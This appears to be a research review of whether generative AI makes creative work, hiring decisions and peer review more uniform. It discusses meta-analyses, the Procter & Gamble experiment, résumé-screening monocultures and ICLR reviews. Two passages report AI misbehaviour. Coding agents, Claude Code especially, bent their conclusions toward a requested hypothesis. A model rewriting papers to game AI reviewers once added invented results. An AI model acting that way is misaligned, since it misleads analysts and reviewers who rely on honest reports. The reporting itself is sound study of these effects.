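Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) found this pattern when they reanalyzed data from Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung, who had asked people to brainstorm with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help. Judges had rated the ChatGPT group's ideas as more creative, but they scored one idea at a time, so their ratings didn't measure repetition. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch compared the ideas with one another and found that those from ChatGPT users were less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. When the task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently called their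 toy the "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas from people working without ChatGPT were all distinct.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reanalysed four data sets and found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were more alike than people's ideas in every comparison. The size of the difference varied widely, with standardized effects ranging from 0.38, which researchers usually call small, to 5.54, at which the two groups' scores would hardly overlap.

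These effects can be so large because of how they are calculated. A standardized effect is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so it depends on what counts as one score. Suppose an assistant raises the average similarity between ideas from 0.40 to 0.45. If each pair of ideas gets its own score and those scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the effect is 0.33. But *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* first averages each idea's similarity to all the others, which cancels out much of the variation between pairs. If that reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, the effect is 1.0 for the same ideas. An organization should therefore also ask for the raw averages and some examples.

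Percentages can mislead in a similar way. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) cites an experiment by Chen and Chan in which the similarity of advertising copy rose by 60% when AI wrote the text for people and by 32% when it reviewed what they had written. These figures are useful for comparing the two uses of AI, but they don't measure how similar the copy became. A rise from 0.10 to 0.16 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.80 are both 60%, but only the second would be obvious to someone reading the advertisements.

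### Why two meta-analyses disagree

Two meta-analyses, which pool the standardized effects of many studies, have estimated how much AI reduces the diversity of creative work, and one estimate is more than twice the other.

| | Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity* | de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that measured diversity | 4 | 19 |
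| Effect sizes | 6 | 61 |
| End of the literature search | May 2025 | Early 2026 |
| Pooled loss of diversity | 0.86 | 0.33 |

The 0.33 figure comes from the conference version of the second paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). If similarity scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.33 means that a randomly chosen score from the AI group will exceed one from the other group 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For an effect of 0.86, it will do so 73% of the time.

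Holzner and colleagues reviewed 28 studies, but most compared the creativity of people and machines without measuring how varied the ideas were. Their estimate of the loss of diversity comes from 1,017 participants, and one outlier accounts for much of it. Without that outlier, the estimated loss is 0.66. There was also too little remaining evidence for the usual tests of publication bias.

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* fits poorly in a comparison with the other three studies. It compared stories by 59 people with stories by 60 models, so it appears to measure what models write alone rather than what people write with help. Models tend to repeat themselves more than people who edit model output, so including this study probably makes the loss of variety look larger.

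Two of the other studies supplied two effects each. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, both AI groups share a comparison group, so if that group happened to write unusually varied stories, both effects would be too large. Holzner and colleagues treat all six effects as independent, which makes their 95% interval (0.40 to 1.33) too narrow. De Rooij and Biskjaer used a three-level model, which allows for several effects from one study.

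The later review also covers a wider range of work, including visual art, open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip, and comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools spread (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). Many of the later writers in the before-and-after comparisons probably didn't use AI, which would make the measured effect smaller.

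De Rooij and Biskjaer also found that effects were strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in exercises like the paperclip one. Office work consists mostly of defined problems, so the pooled average of 0.33 could be too low for an organization that uses AI to propose solutions, though it could be too high for one whose staff only use AI to check their work.

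The pooled average is a poor guide to the effect in any particular workplace, because the effects in Holzner and colleagues' analysis vary so much. By a rough calculation from their figures, a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a loss of 2.0 to a gain of 0.3.

Both meta-analyses concern outputs. De Rooij and Biskjaer told Dolan that AI can lead people "to think alike", but nearly all of their data measure what people produced while they had access to AI. The most relevant exception is a small set of studies that gave people a new task after they had stopped using AI. The participants' later work was still more alike, which would be hard to explain if the model had only supplied some of their sentences. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

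Holzner and colleagues also found that people who worked with AI performed slightly better on creative tasks on average, with an effect size of 0.27. The benefit was concentrated among laypeople and was close to zero for academics and business professionals. If that holds up, professional staff could lose variety without getting better ideas, although the loss of variety among business participants was too uncertain to be statistically significant.

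### Do rival models offer different ideas?

Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett (2026) tested whether rival models' ideas differ from one another as much as people's do. As Dolan reports, they gave verbal creativity tests to 22 commercial chatbots and 102 people. The tests included listing unusual uses for everyday objects and naming words as unrelated as possible.

Individually, the chatbots did as well as the average person or slightly better, but on every task their answers were significantly more alike than people's. Wenger and Kenett tried to increase the variety by making the models choose words more randomly, but the models began to write nonsense before their answers became as varied as people's.

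This result comes from models answering the same short questions without people involved. Employees ask about different things, add details the model doesn't know, and discard much of what it suggests, all of which could restore variety. Similar creative answers also don't establish that two models would make the same mistake in a budget, since the comparison of 38 language models found almost no relationship between similar answers and shared errors. For a department that uses chatbots to come up with ideas, however, adding a second vendor does little to increase variety unless people also ask different questions.

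### The Procter & Gamble experiment

Most of these experiments recruited students or people from online panels. In the field experiment *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues instead studied 791 research and commercial staff at Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, they randomly assigned the staff to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4. Each pair had one research employee and one commercial employee.

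Experts who didn't know which condition a proposal came from rated its quality. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. The experts also rated how technical each proposal was, from 1 to 7. This rating is closer to a measure of judgment than a measure of style would be, because a proposal is a recommendation. An engineer who suggests a new material and a marketer who suggests new packaging disagree about how to solve the problem.

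Among people who worked alone, AI eliminated the difference between the two professions' proposals. The article shows this in two graphs but doesn't estimate how large the difference was or how precisely the researchers measured it.

AI also changed the proposals from pairs. Without AI, they clustered at the technical and commercial ends of the scale, which the researchers think reflects whichever member dominated. With AI, they formed a single cluster. A coefficient that measures how strongly a distribution divides into two groups was 0.564 without AI and 0.482 with it. Values above about 0.555 usually indicate two groups, so the pairs without AI were just above that threshold. If the researchers are right about dominance, the assistant may have given the quieter member's profession more weight, which is a good reason for proposals to converge.

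Each person's view can broaden while the departments become more alike. Suppose every engineer considers the same six technical points and every marketer the same six commercial points, so that the firm considers twelve. Suppose also that, after using an assistant, everyone considers the same eight points, four of each kind. Each person now considers more points and has reason to feel better informed, but the total across the firm has fallen from twelve to eight.

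Ratings of the proposals can show the same thing. When departments are equally large, their total variance divides into two parts:

total variance = average variance within departments + variance between department averages

Suppose the engineers' proposals average 5 on the technical scale and the marketers' average 3, with a variance of 1 within each department. The variance between the averages is also 1, so the total is 2. If an assistant makes the two averages equal and changes nothing else, the total falls to 1, and the standard deviation of the whole firm falls by 29%. An analyst who measured spread separately in each department would find no change. An organization that relies on disagreement between professions should calculate the variance both within and between departments.

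Closing the gap did not visibly reduce quality at Procter & Gamble. More technical proposals were neither better nor worse on average, and the difference in quality between a participant's best and worst initial ideas was about the same with and without AI. However, these results don't measure how varied the ideas were, since equally good proposals can be identical.

The researchers report in an endnote that AI-assisted proposals had more similar embeddings, but they give no figure. Proposals by individuals with AI were also longer, at about 890 words compared with 380 for individuals without it. As Liu and Shu showed, longer texts can score as more similar even when their content doesn't change. The researchers mention no adjustment for length, so their result is weak evidence that the proposals' ideas converged.

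In many of the AI-assisted proposals, more than 75% of the sentences came from the assistant. The balance between technical and commercial content may therefore partly reflect the assistant's text rather than the submitters' views. The researchers ask whether working this way builds knowledge or only gives temporary access to it. One way to find out would be to have an engineer and a marketer assess a third person's proposal a month later, without AI.

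The experiment included one direct test of judgment. Participants came up with five ideas and chose one to develop, and the researchers checked whether experts had rated that idea highest. Pairs without AI chose their top-rated idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI and 20% for guessing. Given the size of the groups, chance would seldom produce a 13-point gap. But this was one of several exploratory comparisons, so it needs to be repeated.

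The researchers suggest that the assistant may have praised whatever people showed it, or that people may have had a weaker understanding of ideas they hadn't developed alone. They also note that participants may not have used AI when choosing. The AI users weren't overconfident, and were 9.2 percentage points less likely than the control group to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth. Their ideas were better to begin with, so the ones they chose were still better on average. The comparison measures how accurately people chose, and the researchers don't report whether those choices also became more alike.

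### Coding agents with varied methods

AI systems don't always settle on one way of working. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agents used the same survey data with which 73 teams of human researchers had already answered the question. Each agent completed the task twenty times, with no human help and no memory of earlier attempts. Like the human teams' work, each attempt could include many statistical analyses.

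The researchers recorded 174 choices about method, such as which countries to include and which statistical model to use. They then measured the similarity of each pair of analyses by dividing the number of choices they shared by the number that appeared in either.

| | 20 human teams | 20 runs of Claude Code | 20 runs of Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Median similarity of two analyses | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
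| Largest set of identical analyses | 3 | 18 | 17 |

Claude Code's analyses were about as varied as people's. Codex ran as many analyses as the human teams, but its analyses were much more alike, which fits poorly with the paper's summary that Codex "matches human methodological diversity".

Even Claude Code's result is less reassuring than it looks, because the median similarity doesn't distinguish variety within runs from variety between them. If all twenty runs had tried the same fifty analyses, any two analyses might still have little in common, even though the runs would be identical. That would repeat the Procter & Gamble pattern, in which each piece of work is broad but the pieces resemble one another. Comparing the main analysis of each run would show whether the runs differ.

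Both agents also chose from a narrower range of countries than the human teams did. Half of the Claude Code runs used the thirteen countries of an earlier published study, compared with 30% of the Codex runs and 25% of the human teams. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, but only 10% of the Claude Code runs and 5% of the Codex runs did. A research department that delegated this question to agents could end up with many statistical techniques but little evidence about Eastern Europe. But Claude Code routinely examined two measures of immigration together in its main analysis, which none of the twenty human teams did, so an agent can also add an approach that a group lacks.

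The agents' conclusions are judgments, though made by machines. Under neutral instructions, 2 of the 20 Claude Code runs and 3 of the 20 Codex runs concluded that immigration reduces support, close to the share of human teams that did (8 of 72). Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The number of runs reaching that conclusion rose only from 3 to 5 for Codex, but from 2 to 18 for Claude Code, even though Claude Code's estimates stayed almost the same. Many of its runs no longer stated in advance what evidence would count as support for the hypothesis.

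A milder instruction, which only told the agents that they believed immigration reduces support, had no clear effect on their conclusions. So agents don't adopt every slant they are given, but an explicit request for a particular answer can change their conclusions. If a company put such a request into a template that all its analysts used, nearly all their reports could reach the same conclusion even if their methods remained varied, and an audit of methods alone would not detect this.

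This study can't show whether analysts would have accepted the agents' conclusions, because no person used the agents' work. A careful analyst might have noticed that the estimates didn't support the report, but one who read only the final paragraph would have had no reason to object.

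## Evidence from hiring

Suppose five employers each receive applications from the same ten people and interview six of them. If every employer chooses independently and all applicants are equally likely to be chosen, each applicant has about a 1% chance of getting no interviews. If the employers all rank the applicants in the same order, the same four people get no interviews. Each employer turns down four people either way, so it can't see the difference in its own records.

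In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues described outcome homogenization. In its most serious form, systemic rejection, every employer a person applies to rejects them. Those rejections may be correct if the person can't do the work. But if all the employers make the same mistake about an applicant, no other employer is left to correct it.

### One vendor, 156 employers

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for systemic rejection in the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions.

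The pymetrics algorithms were classifiers, not language-model assistants. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The classifier scored every applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

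On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for people to review by hand. They don't know what the employers did with the recommendations.

The classifiers could be expected to agree with one another because twelve of the games were the same for every position and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days. One poor performance on the games could therefore affect every application the person made in that time.

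Of the people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% got no recommendation from pymetrics. Of those who applied to exactly ten, 4% got none. The 10% figure is more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people, while the 4% figure is based on only 522, about 21 of whom got no recommendation. Both figures are based on positions rather than employers, and some people may have applied to several positions at the same company.

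### How many rejections would chance produce?

Ten employers would all reject some people even if they decided independently. A simple estimate of the share of people this would happen to is the average rejection rate raised to the tenth power, which is 0.016%, or one person in about 6,100. By that estimate, 4% is about 250 times the chance rate.

But rejection rates differ across positions, and applicants choose where to apply. Suppose the rejection rate is 63.6% for half of the positions and 20% for the other half, which averages 41.8%.

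| Where people apply | Chance of ten independent rejections |
|---|---|
| All positions reject 41.8% | 0.016% |
| Half the people apply only to strict positions, half only to lenient ones | 0.54% |
| Everyone applies to five strict and five lenient positions | 0.003% |

The average rejection rate is the same in all three rows, yet the chance rate in the second is more than 30 times that in the first. Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculate a separate chance for each applicant. If q₁ is the share of applicants that the first position rejects, q₂ the share that the second rejects, and so on, then for someone who applied to k positions:

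chance of rejection everywhere = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ

The baseline is the average of these chances over everyone who applied to k positions. It is the rate we would expect if a different random person replaced each applicant at every position. Systemic rejection exceeded this baseline at every number of applications, by far more than sampling error could explain.

The baseline accounts for differences in how strict positions are, but not for differences in how strong applicants are. Suppose ten positions are equally strict, and half of the applicants are weak and fail at each position 63.6% of the time, while the other half are strong and fail 20% of the time. Even if the employers share nothing, 0.54% of applicants will fail at all ten positions, compared with a baseline of 0.016%. An excess over the baseline therefore shows that the classifiers tended to agree about people, but not that they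 agreed because one vendor built them or that they were wrong.

Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters to test whether systemic rejection also exceeds the baseline when employers don't share a vendor. The experiment sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, which called back about a quarter of the applicants. The rate of systemic rejection matched the baseline closely. For example, of 124 fictitious applicants with ten applications each, 3.2% heard back from no one, compared with 6.4% expected by chance. Across applicants with different numbers of applications, the differences from the baseline were no larger than chance would produce (p = 0.69).

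This support is weaker than it seems. Kline and colleagues deliberately made their résumés equally appealing, so employers had hardly any weak applicants to agree about. One would expect decisions about such résumés to look independent, whoever does the screening. Some of the companies also used algorithms, so the comparison isn't strictly with human-run hiring. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that the paper contains no causal evidence.

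The observed rate could also be too high. People who get a job usually stop applying, so those who reach ten applications probably include unusually many people whom the classifiers kept rejecting.

Bommasani and colleagues avoided that problem with a simulation in which pymetrics scored 1,000 randomly chosen applicants for jobs they had never applied for. It produced results for 939 people from 495 classifiers. Even the least successful person received 52 recommendations, but someone with that record who picked ten classifiers at random would be rejected by all ten about a third of the time.

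Since nobody applies for every job, the researchers then limited each person to classifiers that shared at least one applicant with a classifier the person had actually faced. This left an average of 145 classifiers per person. When the researchers drew at random from these, people had to apply to 25 before the rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 under the baseline. Differences between applicants could still explain this gap, but persistence can't, because the researchers chose the number of applications.

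### Language models that read résumés

Language models that screen résumés work differently from game-based classifiers, and there is no comparable set of real decisions made by them. Researchers have instead given the same applicants to many models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) first tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of the agreement may occur because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

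Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared some of these ratings with ratings they made themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. At that correlation, 20 models provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. The figure of 0.65 probably overstates how similar the models' errors are, because any peculiarity in the researchers' ratings would look like an error that all the models shared.

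They then simulated employers who use these ratings to interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If every employer used the same model, 75% would get none, because all the employers would interview the same quarter. Using different models therefore prevented most of the systemic rejection in this simulation, even though the models' errors were far from independent.

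*AutoScreen-FW* (2026) reports only limited agreement between several language models' final verdicts on résumés, and some models scored more harshly than others. How much models agree probably depends on the instructions they receive and on how much the applicants differ.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examined where the agreement comes from. The researchers tested ten open models from different developers, each in a base version trained only to predict text and a post-trained version trained further to be a useful assistant. Each model repeatedly chose which of two invented candidates to call back for a job. The researchers covered 76 occupations and varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age.

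A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival in more than half of the trials. The base models excluded 5.6% of candidates, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%. If each model had favored one candidate at random, the figure would have been about 1%.

However, this measure can also rise because the models have become better at judging candidates. If all ten models always recognized the better of two candidates, they would all reject the weaker one in each pair, and so exclude half of all candidates. Bone and colleagues found some evidence of such an improvement. How well candidates' skills, degrees and job titles matched the vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, up from 9.3% in the base models'. Race, gender and age explained only 1.6%, up from 1.5%. Bone and colleagues conclude that most of the added agreement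 did not come from shared demographic bias.

Eight of the ten models became less favorable to older candidates after post-training, and the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. An older applicant rejected by one of these models would often do no better with another.

The match with the vacancy is also only a rough guide to who would do the job well, because Bone and colleagues calculated it from the similarity of short texts. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested models on résumés whose correct ranking was known and found that many could not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate. Agreement between models therefore does not prove that they have found the best person.

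### Who ends up with a job?

All of these studies count people who fail a screening stage. Hedden and Raghavan argue that the important outcome is who ends up with a job, and that a shared algorithm doesn't change how many people do. If 90 companies each hire one person from a pool of 100, ten people are left without a job whether or not the companies share an algorithm. A company whose first choice has already taken another job hires the next person on its list, so someone rejected by one company isn't necessarily rejected by all of them.

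When companies use different algorithms, they can also reject candidates whom they all like. In one of their examples, two companies each hire one of three candidates. The first company ranks them A, B, C and the second ranks them C, B, A, so they hire A and C and reject B, who is second on both lists. If both companies had used the ranking A, B, C, they would have hired A and B.

This is a strong reason not to read the 4% in the pymetrics data as a measure of added unemployment. Pymetrics recommended everyone above a fixed score, regardless of how many jobs there were. If its classifiers had disagreed more, more people would have received at least one recommendation, but the employers would not have had more jobs to offer. In the experiment by Bone and colleagues, the number of callbacks was also fixed, because one candidate in each pair always won. The post-trained models gave those callbacks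 more consistently to the same people.

Kim and colleagues also simulated the next step, with 60 applicants competing for 30 jobs. As Hedden and Raghavan would predict, when every employer used the same model, applicants who found work tended to get jobs they preferred, because they had several offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely. Applying to 30 employers instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of getting a job, whereas it increased that chance sevenfold when employers ranked people at random.

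Employers did worse with a shared model. In a smaller market, where the researchers had rated the applicants, the best-rated applicants were less likely to find work if every employer used the same randomly chosen model than if they used different ones. But employers did best when they used the latest model from each of several companies. These models had more correlated errors than a random selection, but they were more accurate. This fits Hedden and Raghavan's view that a shared algorithm is mainly a problem when it is no better than what it replaces.

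Their argument is less convincing about effects over time. Even if the number of people without work stays the same, one person might be unemployed for ten months instead of ten people for one month each. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance, so it would not keep rejecting the same people. They also note that varied algorithms might reject the same people year after year. But the pymetrics classifiers scored applicants on game results, not qualifications, and reused those results for 330 days. Taking a course after a run of rejections would not improve an applicant's score.

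Hedden and Raghavan find another objection more compelling, that employers may never discover that a shared algorithm is wrong. If it underrates a capable person and nobody hires them, no employer sees how well they would have worked. In their simulations of repeated hiring, companies that started with separate information learned more about who the best candidates were than companies that shared the same limited information. Companies that pooled all the separate information into one algorithm learned about as much and made better hires, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that companies could do this in practice.

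None of the studies followed real applicants until they found work. The pymetrics records therefore can't show whether systemic rejection lengthened anyone's unemployment, or whether the people it affected would have done the jobs well.

### When recruiters and applicants use assistants

A recruiter who asks an assistant about an applicant can still overrule it. Experiments in which several recruiters judge the same applicants with and without a shared assistant are hard to find, so we know little about how much using one makes their own opinions converge.

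*Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) provides tentative evidence from a deployed system. Recruiters saw the system's assessment of a candidate before recording their own. Of the 927 values they recorded, such as whether the person's seniority suited the job, 924 matched the language model's. The recruiters may have reached the same judgments independently, or they may have accepted what was on the screen. To find out, the company would have to hide the assessment from some recruiters. The sample is also selective, because recruiters recorded values for only 120 of 873 reviews.

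More is known about applicants. Cover letters used to differ partly because some people tailored them to the job and others sent the same letter everywhere. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies what happened when Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short-term work, gave some members a tool that wrote tailored letters in one click. The data include more than five million applications from 2023.

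Using the tool made letters much more tailored, and people who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most. After its launch, the correlation between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. The correlation between being contacted and the platform's reputation score, which summarizes a worker's past jobs, rose by 22%.

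If employers rely more on workers' reputation scores, their judgments could narrow even if no employer uses an assistant. Every employer sees the same score, whereas a letter written for one job gives that employer information the others don't have. Relying more on the score therefore makes employers more likely to favor the same established workers and overlook the same newcomers. Cui and colleagues raise the concern about newcomers, but they didn't measure whether employers' choices became more alike.

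Employers may also lose information about ability. Using data from the same platform, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that before language models spread, employers valued an application one standard deviation more tailored than average about as much as a $26 discount. More tailored applications also predicted who would complete the job, but this link disappeared after language models spread.

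Galdin and Silbert then used an economic model to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The researchers inferred ability from how workers bid and how much effort they put in. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the months after the tool's launch, so the real effect may have been smaller, or slower to appear.

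### What an employer can measure alone

An employer can find out whether its screening tool makes mistakes, even if it can't see whether other employers make the same ones. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the screen and see how they fare. If the applicants the tool would have rejected do about as well in interviews and on the job as those it recommended, the tool is turning away good people. The interviewers shouldn't know who belongs to which group.

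An employer can also see whether rejections fall more heavily on one group, provided it checks each position separately. American regulators look more closely when a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all the pymetrics applications, the rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, which passes. Yet 10.6% of the positions with enough data fell short for Black applicants, because favorable results elsewhere had hidden the gaps. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes the tools as increasing racial bias, but the study didn't measure how the same employers hired without them.)

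An employer can run a shared-case panel on past applications to see whether its recruiters' judgments have narrowed. It can also run a second vendor's tool on those applications. If the second tool rejects mostly the same people, switching vendors will do little to widen the pool. A large employer can also count the people its tool rejected for every position they applied for there and compare that number with the baseline.

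### What requires data from several employers

No employer can tell from its own files whether the people it rejects are also rejected elsewhere, because that requires linking each person's applications across companies. A vendor can link applications across its own clients, as pymetrics did for the researchers, but not those that went through a competitor. The workforce reports that American employers file with the government don't help, because they contain totals rather than individual records. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data, while Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard audits that measure how closely different companies' biases match.

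Even linked applications would only show who failed the screening. Researchers would also need employment records to learn whether those people stayed unemployed longer.

Researchers could test the effect of sharing a screening vendor, without access to private files, by repeating the fictitious-résumé experiment with strong and weak candidates. They would send the same résumés to a group of employers that share a vendor and a group that use different ones. If every employer in both groups rejected the weak candidates, but some strong candidates were rejected by every employer only in the group that shares a vendor, the shared tool would be the likely cause.

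## Evidence from peer review

Scientific conferences routinely run something close to a shared-case panel. Several reviewers read the same paper, and each writes a review and gives a score before they discuss it. Some conferences publish the reviews, so an analyst can compare reviewers' reasons and verdicts on thousands of papers. But conferences can't supply a correct answer for each paper or a reliable record of which reviewers used AI.

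### How much human reviewers disagree

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that in 2021 the two committees reached opposite decisions on 23.0% of 882 papers. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%, so their kappa was only 0.34. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The 2014 experiment, with 166 papers, gave almost the same result.

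A committee could be unanimous and still disagree with the other committee. On 24 papers, one committee unanimously wanted to accept the paper and the other unanimously wanted to reject it. Neither committee's chair would have seen any sign that the paper was controversial.

All this disagreement existed before reviewers had chat assistants, so an assistant that brought reviewers closer together might make decisions depend less on luck. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what the reviewers disagree about. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers who handled the 203 split decisions to compare the two sets of reviews, and received answers about 99 papers. In 48% of the answers, the paper was a borderline case and the committees had no real disagreement. Losing that kind of spread would do little harm. In other cases, the committees disagreed about how much the work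 contributed, or one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. If both committees had relied on an assistant that missed the bad proof, their decisions would have matched and the conference would have accepted the paper. All of these disagreements count equally toward the 23.0% figure.

Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, later split the variance of its review scores into three parts in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). One part is shared by all reviewers of a paper (1.28), one reflects each reviewer's general generosity (0.24), and the rest reflects that reviewer's particular view of that paper (1.27). After they adjusted for generosity, about half of the variance came from individual reviewers' opinions.

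Differences in reviewers' generosity, or level noise, made up only 16% of the variance among scores for the same paper, which helps anyone planning a study with similar reviewers. With eight reviewers per arm, each scoring forty papers, such a study could detect a fall of about 21% in the spread of scores.

Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as the goal. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly without being right. Since reviewers will make some errors anyway, Cortes and Lawrence would rather those errors vary, so that the same kind of paper isn't rejected every time.

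Human scores were a poor guide to a paper's later influence. Among 414 accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later (0.05), and among 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, the correlation was weak (0.22). Citations are a rough measure of quality, and accepted papers all had fairly high scores, a narrow range that can weaken the correlation. Still, agreement with human verdicts is an unreliable way to grade AI reviewers.

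### AI-written reviews at ICLR

Baumann and colleagues studied all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference. Pangram's detection software labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. Reviews of different papers had an average embedding similarity of 0.486 if they were AI-generated and 0.467 if they were not.

That difference is small. If you picked one pair of reviews at random from each group, the AI-generated pair would be the more similar one about 58% of the time. The AI-generated reviews were longer, averaging 507 words compared with 424. When the researchers kept only reviews between 261 and 672 words long, the average similarities became 0.480 and 0.471, so about half of the difference disappeared. Their t statistic counts overlapping pairs as separate observations, so it can't show how certain the remaining difference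 is.

The true difference could also be larger, because the comparison group includes reviews that people wrote with AI help and any AI-generated reviews that the software missed. The difference was slightly larger in the sections on weaknesses and questions alone (0.495 against 0.471), so it doesn't come only from stock summaries.

A more basic limitation is that the ICLR analysis compared reviews of different papers. It suggests that AI-generated reviews are repetitive across papers, but it can't show whether two AI-generated reviews of the same paper contain the same objections, which matters more to a committee deciding on that paper.

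To study reviews of the same paper, Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the ICLR papers, using one fixed prompt.

| Average similarity | AI reviews | ICLR reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Different papers, ICLR 2026 | 0.486 | 0.467 |
| Different papers, simulation | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) | 0.470 |
| Same paper, simulation | 0.882 | 0.811 |
| Same paper, simulation, weaknesses and questions only | 0.835 | 0.658 |

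Nearly every review summarizes the paper, which makes even independent reviews of the same paper look alike. Removing the summaries and the lists of strengths made the ICLR reviews much less similar but barely changed the similarity of the AI reviews. The difference in similarity between the two groups is two and a half times as large in the critical sections as in whole reviews.

The simulation gave a larger difference than the real conference partly because it compared reviews of the same paper. But the difference was larger even for reviews of different papers, most likely because the set-up was uniform. Each model reviewed every paper with the same instructions and layout, whereas ICLR reviewers presumably used different models and prompts, and some may have edited the result. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in 21.7% of Claude's simulated reviews, while the most common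 phrase in a sample of 2,000 AI-generated ICLR reviews appeared in 0.8%.

The exact size of the gap in the simulation is uncertain because the simulated reviews averaged 1,341 words, about three times the length of ordinary ICLR reviews, and length can distort embedding similarity. Even so, an organization that gives everyone the same assistant and an approved review template is closer to the simulation than to ICLR, so it will probably see more repetition than the ICLR figures suggest.

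### Do AI reviewers share errors in their scores?

In the simulation, the scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude correlated at 0.49. Scores from two human reviewers of the same paper correlated at 0.14 on these papers and 0.18 across the whole conference. The AI reviewers might agree more because they are better at recognizing good work, or because they make the same errors.

A simple calculation helps to separate these explanations. Suppose that every score reflects the same underlying quality plus an error unrelated to anyone else's. The correlation between AI and human scores should then be the square root of the product of the other two:

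√(0.49 × 0.14) = 0.26

Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15, so the two models seem to respond to something that human reviewers don't. It could be a shared bias or a real quality that people overlook, though with only 60 papers the shortfall could be partly chance. Baumann and colleagues suspect a shared bias from similar training data.

Their experiment on "paper laundering" supports this. They gave a language model a paper and its AI review, and told it to rewrite the paper to get a higher score. The model could not run new experiments. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers checked five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point and found mostly bolder wording, but one had gained a section of invented results. A human reviewer's weakness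 for confident prose affects only the papers that person reads, whereas a rewrite that works on several AI models can raise every score on a panel at once. But nobody tested whether human reviewers would also have preferred the rewritten papers, so some of the increase may be a fair reward for clearer writing.

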